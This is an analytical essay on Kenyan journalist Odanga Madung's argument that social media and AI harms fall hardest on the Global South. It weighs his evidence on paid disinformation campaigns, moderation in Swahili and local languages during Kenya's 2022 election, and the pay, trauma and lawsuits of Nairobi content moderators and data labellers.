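# Odanga Madung's argument that AI and platform harms fall hardest on the Global South

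## What Madung claims and how he came to it

Odanga Madung is a Kenyan data journalist and researcher who argues that social media platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the most harm in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He blames the companies more than the people who abuse their products. Nearly all his evidence is Kenyan, so the wider claim depends on Kenya being typical. In *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, he apologised for using the phrase "Global South". In the same interview he treated biased AI output as a failure of AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. Others use that term mainly for preventing catastrophes caused by very capable systems.

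Madung trained as an actuary, he told DW Akademie, the media-development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. He then worked in advertising for years, and still called himself an "ad man" at heart in Carnegie Council's *Misinformation and the Global Manosphere, with Odanga Madung* (2025). He co-founded and runs Odipo Dev, a research and media advisory firm in Nairobi. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, turned him down for a fellowship in 2019 but later accepted him into its first group of Tech and Society Fellows. He became a senior researcher there, according to Harvard Kennedy School, and has written columns for the Guardian, WIRED and CNN. He held a fellowship at the Kennedy School to study carbon-offset schemes, and Shorenstein Center's *Odanga Madung* lists his next subject as AI in African elections and government.

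### The 2021 study of paid influencers

In May 2021 Kenya's High Court struck down the Building Bridges Initiative, a set of constitutional amendments backed by President Uhuru Kenyatta's government. Around that time Madung and Brian Obilo, a cybersecurity analyst who was also a Mozilla fellow, noticed an odd pattern in Twitter's trending topics for Kenya. Madung said in VICE's *Verified Twitter users in Kenya are being paid to spread disinformation* that certain hashtags shot up for a day and then went flat, unlike ordinary conversation. These hashtags promoted the amendments or attacked the judges and activists who stood in their way.

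The pair tracked the hashtags with social media analysis software, interviewed influencers who had taken part, and collected screenshots and memes. In September 2021 the Mozilla Foundation announced that they had found at least 11 disinformation campaigns, involving about 3,700 accounts and more than 23,000 tweets. Disinformation is false content spread on purpose, while misinformation is any false content, whatever the intent. Eight of the 11 campaigns reached the trending list. The report's own summary, which Hack Liberty's *Incident I00113* reproduces, gives nine campaigns instead of the announcement's 11, and three months of work instead of two. The totals for accounts and tweets agree, so the campaign counts may differ only because the hashtags were grouped differently.

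Anonymous organisers ran the campaigns through WhatsApp groups, where they handed out content, hashtags and targets for the day. An influencer earned roughly $10 to $15 a day for work on three campaigns. A few reached a retainer of about $250 a month, according to the BBC's *Kenyan influencers paid to take 'guerrilla warfare' online*. The money arrived through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile payment service. The influencers would not say who paid them, and Madung and Obilo could not trace the money to its source. One influencer claimed that owners of verified accounts rented them out, but the owners the researchers reached denied it.

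The BBC noted that the study found little evidence that any of this changed opinions about the court case, and in August 2021 the Court of Appeal also ruled against the amendments. There is better evidence of harm to the activists. Some told the researchers that they now censored themselves on Twitter, and a campaigner told the BBC that at least three people had taken a break because of the insults.

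Twitter removed just over 100 accounts. A spokesperson told VICE that the company could not verify the payments but had confirmed at least one network of coordinated accounts, which appeared to be linked to similar activity that Twitter had acted against in 2020.

### From operators to platforms

The removals of 2020 and 2021 did not put the operators out of business. Two months after the first study, Madung and Obilo found the same industry defending Kenyatta against the Pandora Papers, a leak of records about offshore wealth. They counted about 2,000 accounts behaving inauthentically, and two of the hashtags trended (Mozilla Foundation, 2021). Some of the influencers said they had done this work for more than six years without being caught.

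In February 2022, Madung presented evidence in *Exporting Disinformation* that people acting for CitizenGO, a conservative campaign group based in Spain, had hired from the same pool of influencers to attack Kenyan bills on reproductive health and surrogacy. CitizenGO did not answer his questions. Twitter suspended more than 240 accounts, but another campaign using the same tactics appeared before the report was published.

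The 2021 study mostly describes local operators, and Madung never dropped them from his account. After the 2022 election he said that the disinformation campaigns he had seen appeared to be "100% homegrown" (quoted in the Institute for Security Studies' *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?*). His idea of where a remedy had to start did change. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla News Byte, Sept 10 2021*, an interviewer asked him whether removing 100 accounts had fixed the problem. He said no, because the incentives that produced the campaigns remained and Twitter's trending algorithm kept resurfacing such campaigns.

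The figures in Madung's own reports support his point about incentives. The CitizenGO influencers said about 15 people took part, each with several accounts, and earned $10 to $15 per campaign. If all 15 earned that much, one campaign cost $150 to $225 in wages. An agency in Kenya was selling promoted trends, the legitimate way onto the trending list, for $3,500 a day. The 11 CitizenGO campaigns averaged fewer than 2,000 tweets, and ten of them trended. At those prices, an operator who loses a few accounts can replace them and continue.

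Madung criticises the platforms for both their design and their neglect, and he tends not to separate the two complaints. He argues that a trending list rewards anyone who can synchronise a few hundred accounts, and that Twitter knew people were doing this in Kenya but did little until outsiders brought it evidence. In a later profile by the Mozilla Foundation, he dismissed the companies' extra staff and account removals as "cosmetic measures" and said they had to change their algorithms and business models. He compared them to a company that builds a coal factory outside someone's house and leaves the residents to keep their windows shut.

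Of Madung's two complaints, neglect has to explain most of why Kenya would suffer more than other places. The other complaint concerns Twitter's trending feature, which was not unique to Kenya. Madung himself recounts how the London public relations firm Bell Pottinger ran a covert Twitter campaign in South Africa. A flaw that users everywhere share can explain harm in Kenya, but not why the harm should be worse there. A small market may make the flaw worse, since it presumably takes fewer tweets to trend there, but neither study tested that.

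Madung has since qualified his view of what platforms can do. In January 2023 he wrote in the Guardian that they had made it alarmingly easy to incite insurrections and coups. When the Carnegie Council interviewer read this back to him in October 2025, he said the statement was incomplete because, although a spark is easy, "movements are still hard". He now stresses polarisation, which he traces to specific design choices, and how platforms help authoritarian governments regain control after protests.

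### The argument in steps

Madung writes as a journalist, and the parts of his case lie scattered over several years of reports and interviews. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Platforms spend far less on protecting Kenya than on protecting Western elections. In February 2022 Madung wrote that Twitter had not put enough resources into staff, cultural knowledge or internal priority to deal with manipulation in Kenya, where a general election was due that August.
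2. The platforms' staff and tools do not know the country's languages and politics. The same report describes platforms outside the West as lacking "the cultural context, the staff, and the will" to confront disinformation and hate speech. Madung's name for this fault is context bias: a platform applies rules, tools and staff that miss a country's history, politics and laws.
3. Companies place the industry's hardest labour in Kenya. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Nairobi, employ Kenyans on behalf of technology companies. In June 2025 Madung told Hendrix that Kenya's leaders and these firms were treating "the bottom of the food chain of AI" as the country's proper place.
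4. AI systems repeat the pattern. In the same interview he said that the people who build these systems train them on data that ignores the Kenyan context. He put the share of tools made by people who look like his American interviewer at 90%, which is an impression and not a count.
5. Therefore the harm is greatest in Kenya and countries like it.

The labour in step 3 is content moderation and data labelling. Content moderation means finding, labelling, demoting or removing posts that break a platform's rules, and is done by software or by people. It is harder in a low-resource language, which has little digital text and few datasets for building or testing software. In data labelling, also called annotation, people tag, rank or write the examples that companies use to train and filter AI systems.

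Step 1 has some support from outside Madung's work. According to Global Voices' *Twitter and Facebook won't counter disinformation in the upcoming Kenyan elections* (2022), by late April neither Twitter nor Facebook had published a plan for the Kenyan vote like those they had produced for the 2020 American election. The platforms did make promises before polling day, but Madung later charged, in Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow research platforms failed to curb misinformation after Kenyan election* (2022), that they had broken them. The lack of a published plan doesn't show how much the companies spent, and *Exporting Disinformation* contains no spending figures for Kenya or anywhere else. Even a much smaller total might only reflect a smaller number of users, so the step needs a comparison of spending per user or relative to the level of risk.

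Steps 1 to 4 describe what companies put into a country and how they treat it, while step 5 is about what happens to people. To reach step 5, Madung also has to assume that more moderation would prevent harm and that nothing offsets the lack of it. One possible offset is that fewer people are online to see the content. Alphonce Shiundu, Kenya editor of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, told VICE that the 2019 census counted only about 10 million internet users, roughly one Kenyan in four. He did not think this made the country safe, because screenshots from Twitter spread on WhatsApp, and people then talk about them in the markets.

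### Why companies would neglect Kenya

Madung attributes the neglect to commercial incentives. He argues that companies act when they face bad publicity, a risk to their business or the threat of regulation, and that all of these are weaker in the markets he calls their "rest of the world" category. He told the Carnegie Council that "these people are here to make money", and his explanation doesn't require them to wish Kenyans ill.

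His own dealings with Twitter fit the part about publicity. The 2021 removals and the 2022 suspensions both came after he had given the company research that a well-known foundation was about to publish or had just published. Madung wrote that Twitter sometimes invoked its health misinformation policies only under public attention or pressure. He was at first quite hopeful that business risk would also make the company act. In September 2021 he told the Mozilla Foundation that Twitter could "absolutely" be trusted to act even though it sold advertising around these campaigns, since no advertiser wants to appear beside hate speech. He cited 2014 and 2015, when advertisers complained after finding their ads running alongside Islamic State propaganda. That precedent also shows that such pressure depends on advertisers who notice the problem and spend enough to influence the platform.

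Madung told DW Akademie in 2023 that platforms had no transparency obligations in any country where they operate. This was too strong, because the European Union had already adopted its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. But the Act's existence helps his case, since European users had a regulator with some leverage when, on his account, Kenyans had none.

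More regulation by Kenya's government could leave users worse off, even though Madung argues that such pressure would make companies behave better. In the June 2025 interview with Hendrix, he described a push by the ruling party to regulate social media in the name of protecting children from pornography. He thought the platforms were failing on explicit material, and that politicians were using the failure as cover for stifling criticism. After years of attacking the platforms, he was now defending Kenyans' access to them, which he called "a complete flip".

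### Three meanings of "fall hardest"

The conclusion in step 5 can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that Kenyan users see more harmful content than users elsewhere. To show this, a researcher needs a rate, such as harmful posts per thousand viewed, from at least two countries. It can also mean that the same content has worse consequences in Kenya, which requires comparing what followed similar posts in different places. Or it can mean that Kenyans have less chance of getting a post removed or being compensated for an injury, which requires comparing response times, appeals and court outcomes.

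The study of the hashtags against the judges gives stronger evidence about remedy than about exposure or consequences. More than 100 accounts stayed up until Madung and Obilo, two outside researchers, reported on them, which is fair evidence that remedy was poor. The study does not show whether exposure was worse than in richer countries, because it counted 23,000 tweets without a total to compare them with, and Madung and Obilo did not run the same search in a richer country. The evidence on consequences is mixed. Activists withdrew from debate, but opinion does not seem to have shifted and the judges were not deterred.

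TechCabal's *Why Kenya's fragile elections need saner social media* (2022) reports that the violence around Kenya's 2007 election killed 1,000 people and displaced more than 350,000. Some content, such as a false report of a stolen vote, is plausibly more dangerous in Kenya than in a country without that history. But this doesn't show that Kenyans see more such reports than Americans do, or that platforms take longer to remove them.

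Step 3 fits this scheme least well because it concerns workers rather than users. A moderator's exposure comes with the job, so the relevant comparison is with moderators elsewhere, in pay, psychological care and what happens when they sue. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, who directs the Kenyan youth organisation Siasa Place and spoke alongside Madung in the interview with Hendrix, said that the workers' cases had dragged on for more than two years. Slow courts would leave a Kenyan moderator with less remedy than someone doing identical work in Dublin or Texas.

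## Moderation, language and local knowledge

Madung set out most of his evidence for context bias in two reports for the Mozilla Foundation, one published before Kenya's general election of 9 August 2022 and one after. The first covered political videos on TikTok, and the second covered Facebook, Twitter and TikTok in the days around the vote.

### TikTok before the vote

For *From Dance App to Political Mercenary* (2022), Madung searched TikTok for the names of candidates, parties, places and ethnic communities. He judged 132 videos from 33 accounts to be incitement, hate speech or manipulated media. Together they had more than 4 million views, nearly a quarter of them from two videos. One was a clip of William Ruto, then deputy president and a presidential candidate, with a caption claiming that he hated Kikuyus and wanted revenge. The other showed a doctored picture of a candidate in a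 bloody shirt, holding a knife to his own neck.

A third video imitates a detergent advert. Its narrator says that UDA, Ruto's party, can remove "madoadoa" (Swahili for "spots"), and gives Kikuyus, Luhyas, Luos and Kambas as examples. A Tanzanian professor told Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) that people often used the word to spread hatred around the 2007 election. A reviewer who looked it up would find it normal in a detergent advert, while someone who remembered the killings would hear a threat to clear those communities out. The video also includes graphic pictures of earlier election violence, which might have alerted a reviewer who understood none of the words.

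This knowledge also goes out of date. The same professor said that by the 2022 election people were spreading hatred with phrases from a popular song, which would not have been on a list of banned words from 2007.

Moderators' ignorance of Kenya is a weaker explanation for some of Madung's other examples. He found a fake Joe Biden tweet and a fake television bulletin with an invented opinion poll. Checking these takes time more than knowledge of Kenyan history. He told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that much of the content was "so obviously problematic" that no Kenyan media house would publish it. If it was that obvious, either nobody looked or TikTok's rules allowed it. Madung concedes that he could not tell whether some of the ethnic rhetoric met TikTok's definition of hate. TikTok removed several of the videos after seeing his research.

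Madung's evidence on the reviewers comes from former TikTok moderators, chiefly Gadear Ayed. She said she reviewed 1,000 videos a day, sometimes at two or three times normal speed, and could not check whether a video was real. Over an eight-hour shift, that is about 29 seconds per video. She also said TikTok often gave moderators videos in languages they did not know, but her one example was Hebrew. Madung wrote only that this "could explain" the lapses in Kenya. He had no record of who reviewed the Kenyan videos, or whether anyone did.

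Madung also suspected that TikTok's recommendation system was boosting the videos, because many had far more views than their accounts had followers. But he had no data on what appeared in users' feeds, and it is normal on TikTok for a video's views to far exceed its account's followers. As he explained in Meyer's *Mozilla is probing TikTok's role in elections* (2023), someone running a disinformation campaign there doesn't have to build an audience, because the app provides one for any video with the right appeal.

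Madung searched specifically for violations, so his sample shows that they existed and that people watched them. Like the 2021 hashtag study, it doesn't show how common violations were or offer a comparison with a richer country.

### The August 2022 election

Before the vote, all three companies promised fact-checking partnerships, digital literacy programmes and the labelling or removal of harmful posts. In *Opaque and Overstretched, Part II*, Madung compared those promises with what the companies did. Twitter and TikTok put warnings on some posts that called a race before the electoral commission did, but left others unlabelled, even some that made the same claim. Facebook barely used such labels. Dennis Itumbi, a strategist in Ruto's coalition, declared on Facebook Live that Ruto had won, and the broadcast drew over 370,000 views without a warning.

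Itumbi's claim proved correct when the commission declared Ruto the winner on 15 August. Before then, a reviewer could have labelled it premature without knowing the result. Madung argues that patchy labelling can be worse than none, because false posts without a label look more credible. He gives no totals for labelled and unlabelled posts, so it is hard to say how patchy the labelling was.

His evidence on advertising is firmer, because it comes from Meta's own public archive. Kenyan law forbids campaigning on polling day and the two days before it, yet Madung found political adverts running on Facebook during this silence period. In Mombasa's postponed vote for governor later in August, one candidate ran 17 adverts in the silence period. Madung also found seven adverts that broke Meta's own rules by announcing results or tallies early. Meanwhile, Meta had told American advertisers that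 they could not run adverts on political issues from 1 to 8 November.

The American restriction is the closest either report comes to a comparison with a rich country, and it supports Madung's argument. Meta limited political adverts before an American vote but did not enforce a limit that Kenyan law already imposed, leaving advertisers to comply with local electoral law themselves. However, Madung mentions that Meta's advertising system had failed stress tests in the United States as well as in Brazil and Ethiopia.

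Someone could have stopped the adverts in the silence period by looking up a date and switching off a category of advert, without knowing Swahili or remembering 2007. Madung calls this failure context bias too, so his term covers both failing to understand a country and not paying it enough attention. Hiring Kenyan reviewers would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

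Meta replied that it had spent a year preparing for the election and had acted on specific threats in Kenya. It pointed to its Kenyan fact-checking partners and to its advertiser checks and public archive, which have no equivalent for political adverts on television and radio. According to a public comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), the company also worked with radio stations broadcasting in Luo, Kikuyu and Swahili to help people spot misinformation. Madung objected that the reply did not explain why Meta had run adverts during the silence period or sold space for early results.

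Madung accepts that seven adverts may not sound dangerous. He argues that advertising should be the part of Facebook that the company controls most tightly, so failures there suggest worse ones elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but he doesn't say how many political adverts ran in total or how many people saw the seven.

Madung blames the platforms for most of the confusion after voting closed, but his own account contains another cause. The electoral commission published over 46,000 results documents, and newsrooms, parties and charities made separate tallies that put different candidates in front. He also acknowledges that people largely considered the election peaceful, and he worried that the platforms would escape scrutiny as a result. The peaceful outcome makes the 2022 election weak evidence that poor moderation leads to violence, though the posts may still have raised a risk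 that other things kept in check.

### Who reads Kenyan posts

In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, published *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Kiswahili is Swahili's own name for itself). Mona Elswah interviewed 23 people for it, 14 of them current or former moderators, and surveyed 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. She found that contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili posts from all of East Africa. The word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania, but in Kenya it is more likely to mean "gay". Moderators unsure about a Tanzanian post asked a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan.

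This is context bias, but it harms Tanzanians. Kenya seems better served than its neighbours for posts in Swahili. Elswah's interviewees also said that Sama moderated for Meta in Nairobi from 2019 until January 2023, so Facebook had Kenyan reviewers during the election that Madung criticised. Local staff were evidently not enough, perhaps partly because Meta's moderators in Nairobi also had to review English posts from countries as far away as Norway.

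Madung's complaint is better founded for Kenya's other languages, of which there are more than 40. In 2024, the head of Majorel Kenya, TikTok's contractor, told members of parliament that his firm could not deal with content in local dialects. Moderators could only flag it as "foreign content", the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. But TikTok told the same committee that software filtered 95% of content and that people familiar with Kenyan culture and languages reviewed the other 5% (Sharp Daily).

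In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026), Pride Chamisa recounts how Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka, among others, at TikTok's Kenya hub. Tsegay usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and took it down if many people had reported it. Both men have an interest in the matter, since Chamisa sells moderation software for African languages and Platform.coop describes Tsegay as a union organiser. But the contractor had already given parliament much the same account.

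Software also has difficulty with Swahili. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners who build tools to detect harmful content in four low-resource languages, including people who had worked at Meta and TikTok. Language models first cut text into pieces, usually according to how often strings of letters occur together. This suits English, but a Swahili word can carry a whole clause. For example, "tupatane" joins "tu" (we), "pat" (meet) and "ane" (each other), and if the software cuts it in the wrong places, the meaning is lost. Protesters used the word in the hashtag #TupataneTuesday, where the software also had to detect the switch into English. Sheng, the slang of young Nairobians, changes so fast that interviewees found Google Translate better at its older forms than its current ones.

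*Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) is the closest thing to a test across countries. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur surveyed 562 people in ten countries, comparing users of Swahili, Tamil, Quechua and the Arabic of north-west Africa. Only 22% of the Swahili group said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 58% of Tamil speakers and about 42% in each of the other two groups. Swahili speakers also described better results when they reported other people's posts.

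A low removal rate could mean that platforms make fewer mistakes in Swahili or that they miss more content that breaks their rules. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and 79% of the Swahili group worried about misinformation. Still, these answers make it hard to present Kenya as the worst case within the Global South. They can't show how Kenya compares with rich countries, because the researchers surveyed no one in those countries.

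### Spending and staff

When Madung tabulated the companies' preparations for the 2022 election, he had to enter "not reported" for the money each had spent. Shahid and colleagues cite the most useful figure, which dates from 2021: Meta directed 87% of its global misinformation budget to the United States, which had about 10% of its users. Taken at face value, this means Meta spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere, which strongly supports Madung's claim about unequal spending. But the figure doesn't show how much Meta spent on Kenya, because "elsewhere" includes Europe. Some of what Meta built with the American money may also have protected users in other countries.

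In March 2026, TikTok announced another $200,000 to help organisations across sub-Saharan Africa teach people about AI and media, according to Tech-ish (2026). The money comes as advertising credits on TikTok, and none of it pays for moderators.

Public staffing figures don't show how many TikTok moderators work in Swahili or on Kenyan posts. Statista's *Main languages of content moderators on social video platform TikTok* lists English as the most common language in early 2024, with Arabic at about 10% of moderators and Spanish at 7%. Chamisa reports that TikTok also declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover.

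TikTok does publish the number of Kenyan videos it removes, and that number has risen quickly. It removed more than 450,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and almost twice as many in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *TikTok removes more than 884,000 videos in Kenya over guideline violations*. TikTok said it had removed 99.9% of the offending videos in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them (Omondi, 2026, *TikTok removes over 820K Kenyan videos, bans 108K accounts in safety crackdown*).

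That percentage covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it leaves out any threat in Kikuyu that TikTok's software and staff both miss. To judge the system, an outsider would need its recall, the share of harmful posts it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful. TikTok's removal counts provide neither. Shahid and colleagues want regulators to make companies publish both measures for low-resource languages.

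### Does more moderation help the censors?

The main objection to Madung's demands is that a government can use any system a platform builds for removing posts. Kenya's government has shown interest in doing so. In 2024 its information ministry proposed that TikTok screen content for compliance with Kenyan law and send the state quarterly reports on what it had removed, according to JURIST's *Kenya ministry calls for regulation of TikTok rather than outright ban* (2024). TikTok has since joined a working group with the communications regulator and the commission that polices hate speech.

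Elswah and colleagues describe a trade-off that partly supports the objection. Meta, X and YouTube apply broadly the same rules everywhere, so they handle local matters clumsily but have a reason to refuse a government's special requests. TikTok adapts some of its rules to each country. For example, it allows videos about khat, a stimulant leaf, from Kenya but removes those from Tanzania. This shows some local knowledge, but a platform that follows local norms can also silence people who challenge those norms, such as campaigners for women's or gay rights.

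Local knowledge can also help a platform resist the state. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site with about three million users a day, has moderators from each country review posts from that country. One member of its team told Elswah that the site refuses many official requests to remove posts because its staff know why officials want them removed. The site relies heavily on human moderators, which larger platforms may find too expensive to copy.

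Moderators' ignorance can also restrict free speech. If they can't understand a video and go by the number of complaints, anyone who can organise complaints can get it removed. Creators in Ethiopia say this is happening. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026) reports that one of them, Adonay Berhane, who has 5.4 million followers, lost many videos in March 2026 after what he called coordinated reporting. Better language coverage would reduce both this kind of censorship and the number of threats that moderators miss.

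In 2023 Madung told Meyer that the European Union's Digital Services Act could start "waves of positive change", but that companies might obey it in rich countries and stay lax elsewhere. TikTok answered that its guidelines apply everywhere. Madung's worry was justified at least for access to data. The Act gives approved researchers a route to platform data, while Shahid and colleagues found African researchers complaining that TikTok offered its research interface only in the United States and Europe. This lack of access is one reason Kenyan researchers struggle to produce the rates that Madung's reports lack.

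When the companies began to cut back on moderation, Madung told Hendrix that this would give African politicians more excuses for censorship. The head of Internet Sans Frontières, a digital rights group, makes the same argument in Just Security's *The Global Retreat from Content Moderation Is Endangering Free Expression*. Her group and its Kenyan partners monitored X, Facebook and TikTok from January to July 2025 and found strong signs of hate speech in 43% of the posts they analysed. One post called for violence against Muslims "worse than in 2007" and was still up in October with nearly 400,000 views.

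Some of those posts came from a form where users reported abuse, so 43% is not the share of hate speech on Kenyan social media. TikTok's rising removals also suggest that not every platform has abandoned moderation. Madung himself told Hendrix that the region's crackdowns were "knee-jerk reactions" from governments that dislike being held to account. Such governments would probably find another pretext for crackdowns if platforms had less harmful content.

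Madung's change of position is smaller than his phrase "a complete flip" suggests. In 2022 he asked companies to enforce their own rules consistently, work with local groups and let researchers inspect the results. In 2025 he opposed a bill that would give the state more control over what Kenyans post. The two views are compatible, since the bill's supporters would have a weaker case if platforms enforced their own rules.

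Some of his earlier proposals are harder to reconcile with the later ones. He suggested that TikTok could switch off its recommendation feed at sensitive times, but a government facing protests would readily request this. He also faulted Facebook for not applying the two-day limit on campaign adverts in Kenya's electoral law. That limit is far narrower than the false-information law that the authorities use to arrest bloggers, but Madung has not said how a company should decide which Kenyan laws to enforce.

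The problem is worst with manipulated images. In 2022 Madung wanted TikTok to enforce its ban on misleading synthetic media. In 2025 he defended Billy Mwangi and other young Kenyans, who he says were abducted for posting AI-generated pictures that mocked the president. TikTok's rule covered only content that misleads people in a way that could cause harm, so as written it allowed satire. But to apply the rule, a reviewer has to know Kenyan politics well enough to tell a joke from a forgery, and a reviewer who watches 1,000 videos a day has about half a minute for each.

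## Moderation and data-labelling work in Kenya

Moderators who have half a minute to review each video usually work for an outsourcing firm, which hires the staff, runs the office and supervises the shifts under a contract with a company such as Meta. Sama, the best-documented of these firms in Nairobi, has its headquarters in San Francisco and had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya in 2025. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to reduce poverty by giving poor people digital work, a model known as impact sourcing. It later became a for-profit company and raised about $85 million from investors.

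In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) draw on fieldwork at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023 to describe how people get these jobs. Applicants who meet Sama's criteria for disadvantage can take a ten-day course, with $5 a day for transport and meals. Sama then assigns successful trainees to a client's project, at that time usually on a contract of one to three months. When the client needs less work, Sama puts people "on the bench", without pay, until it has another project for them. Managers estimated that at any time about 40,000 people had applied, 2,000 had finished the course and 1,000 were on the bench. A client can therefore add or drop hundreds of workers quickly, while the workers lose income between projects.

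In his interview with Madung, Hendrix observed that firms known for moderation had begun to label data for AI. Sama, however, was already labelling data when it took on Facebook moderation. It went on to provide most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). In March 2023 Sama gave up moderation, which passed to a rival contractor, Majorel. Sama continued to label data, including footage from Meta's smart glasses.

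### Madung's argument about jobs

Madung told Hendrix that technology companies present themselves as "bringers of jobs", which he linked to a white saviour complex. He said that when workers complain of trauma from watching child abuse, the companies ask whether they want jobs. The digital jobs that President William Ruto promises young Kenyans, he added, are the same ones workers are campaigning to make "more dignified". Madung had met moderators with master's degrees and PhDs, and he objected that "this is the imagination our leaders have for us". To show how close the government and the companies had become, he recalled that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, spoke at Ruto's first Independence Day celebration as president.

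Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, his fellow guest, talked mainly about law and organising. She said that Kenya's Employment Act does not recognise this kind of work and that the government's draft outsourcing policy leaned towards business. Many workers were blacklisted, and some had gone back to abusive employers because they could find no other work. Higher pay and better legal protection would address most of her complaints but would not fully address Madung's, because even a well-run labelling centre would leave educated Kenyans doing the least valued work in AI.

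His point about education has some support. Of the 46 people Muldoon and colleagues interviewed, 30 had a degree, although the sample included managers. Yet Sama reported in early 2023 that 70% of its impact-sourcing hires in Nairobi had been living on less than $1.90 a day. Both can be true in a country where graduates struggle to find work. The researchers also found that some managers preferred graduates because they learned faster, which works against Sama's stated purpose of hiring people with few other job opportunities.

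Evidence also supports his claim about politicians. Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers. Parliament was then considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses, and 35 workers had challenged it in court. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the first lawsuit against Sama was brought to the president's attention.

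### Pay and conditions

The best-known pay figures come from TIME magazine, which reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers took home less than $2 an hour for labelling toxic text for OpenAI, while OpenAI paid Sama about $12 an hour. Sama also had to cover offices, equipment and supervisors from the difference. But if Sama had doubled wages and passed on the whole cost, OpenAI's bill would have risen by only about a sixth.

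In court papers, former Facebook moderators allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Lower prices in Nairobi would probably offset only part of that roughly ninefold gap.

Muldoon and colleagues found that Sama sometimes fell short of its own living-wage standard. It had calculated a living wage of 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022, about $200, but one worker's payslip showed base pay of 23,805. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the benchmark once bonuses and benefits were included. Workers also described unpaid overtime to meet targets and said male managers offered women jobs in return for sex. Sama had arranged most of the interviews, which makes it less likely that the researchers heard only from people with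 a grievance. The researchers also recruited some current and former workers independently, including people who had lost their jobs.

After seeing Fairwork's findings, Sama raised base pay to its living-wage figure, promised 12-month contracts and stopped using screen-monitoring software. Fairwork then raised Sama's score from 0 to 5 out of 10. By the 2025 follow-up, the score had fallen to 3. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments, and 12-month contracts had not become the default. Sama had refused the researchers access to its sites, and Fairwork gives points only for what it can verify, so some of the fall may reflect missing evidence rather than worse conditions.

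Sama's minimum monthly pay in Kenya rose to 30,805 shillings ($238) in August 2025, or about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork considers this below a living wage because Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding dependants.

The evidence on trauma comes mainly from people who are suing. One moderator told the court that on his first day he watched Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, kill five men who had been made to dig their own graves. He said he used to be cheerful and was now "always sad and quick to anger". The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the former moderators. Lawyers submitted these diagnoses for the case. The diagnoses do not show how common the disorder is among all moderators, but they are much stronger evidence than the workers' statements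 alone. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health.

### The case for the jobs

The best evidence in Sama's favour is a randomised trial that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 2017 to 2020. Muldoon and colleagues report that people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average over three years than those who did not. This benefit is large, but far smaller than the 3.6-fold rise in earnings that Sama advertises. Sama's figure compares workers' pay before and after they joined, so it includes gains that some of them would have made anyway by finding better-paid work elsewhere.

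Sama also compares well with other local employers. Managers said its wages were 10 to 15% above the going rate for outsourcing in East Africa, and workers who had worked at other firms mostly agreed that it was one of the better ones. Some had paid off debts, bought assets or supported parents and siblings.

The value of these jobs depends on what other work is available, and estimates of unemployment in Kenya vary widely. Wako-Ojiwa said that Kenya was "68% unemployed" but gave no source. Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for people aged 15 to 24. Official unemployment rates usually leave out people who get by on odd jobs, so the lower figure understates how hard it is to find steady work. In early 2023, Sama said 76% of its impact-sourcing hires in Nairobi had been unemployed or underemployed.

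This is a good argument for having the jobs, but it does not justify their worst features. Madung does not ask companies to withdraw the jobs, and a worker can be better off with a job at Sama and still have a right to psychiatric care or paid overtime. It is harder to say whether clients would pay for those improvements or take the work elsewhere. Muldoon and colleagues warn that small differences in cost can move a contract to another continent.

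### The lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and poor mental health support. In March 2023 a larger group of moderators sued over their dismissal when Sama closed its moderation centre. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators, but the courts disagreed. Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case in February 2023, partly because it earns advertising revenue in Kenya. In the larger case, another judge treated Meta as the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024. Workers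 can therefore sue Meta in Kenya, but no court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

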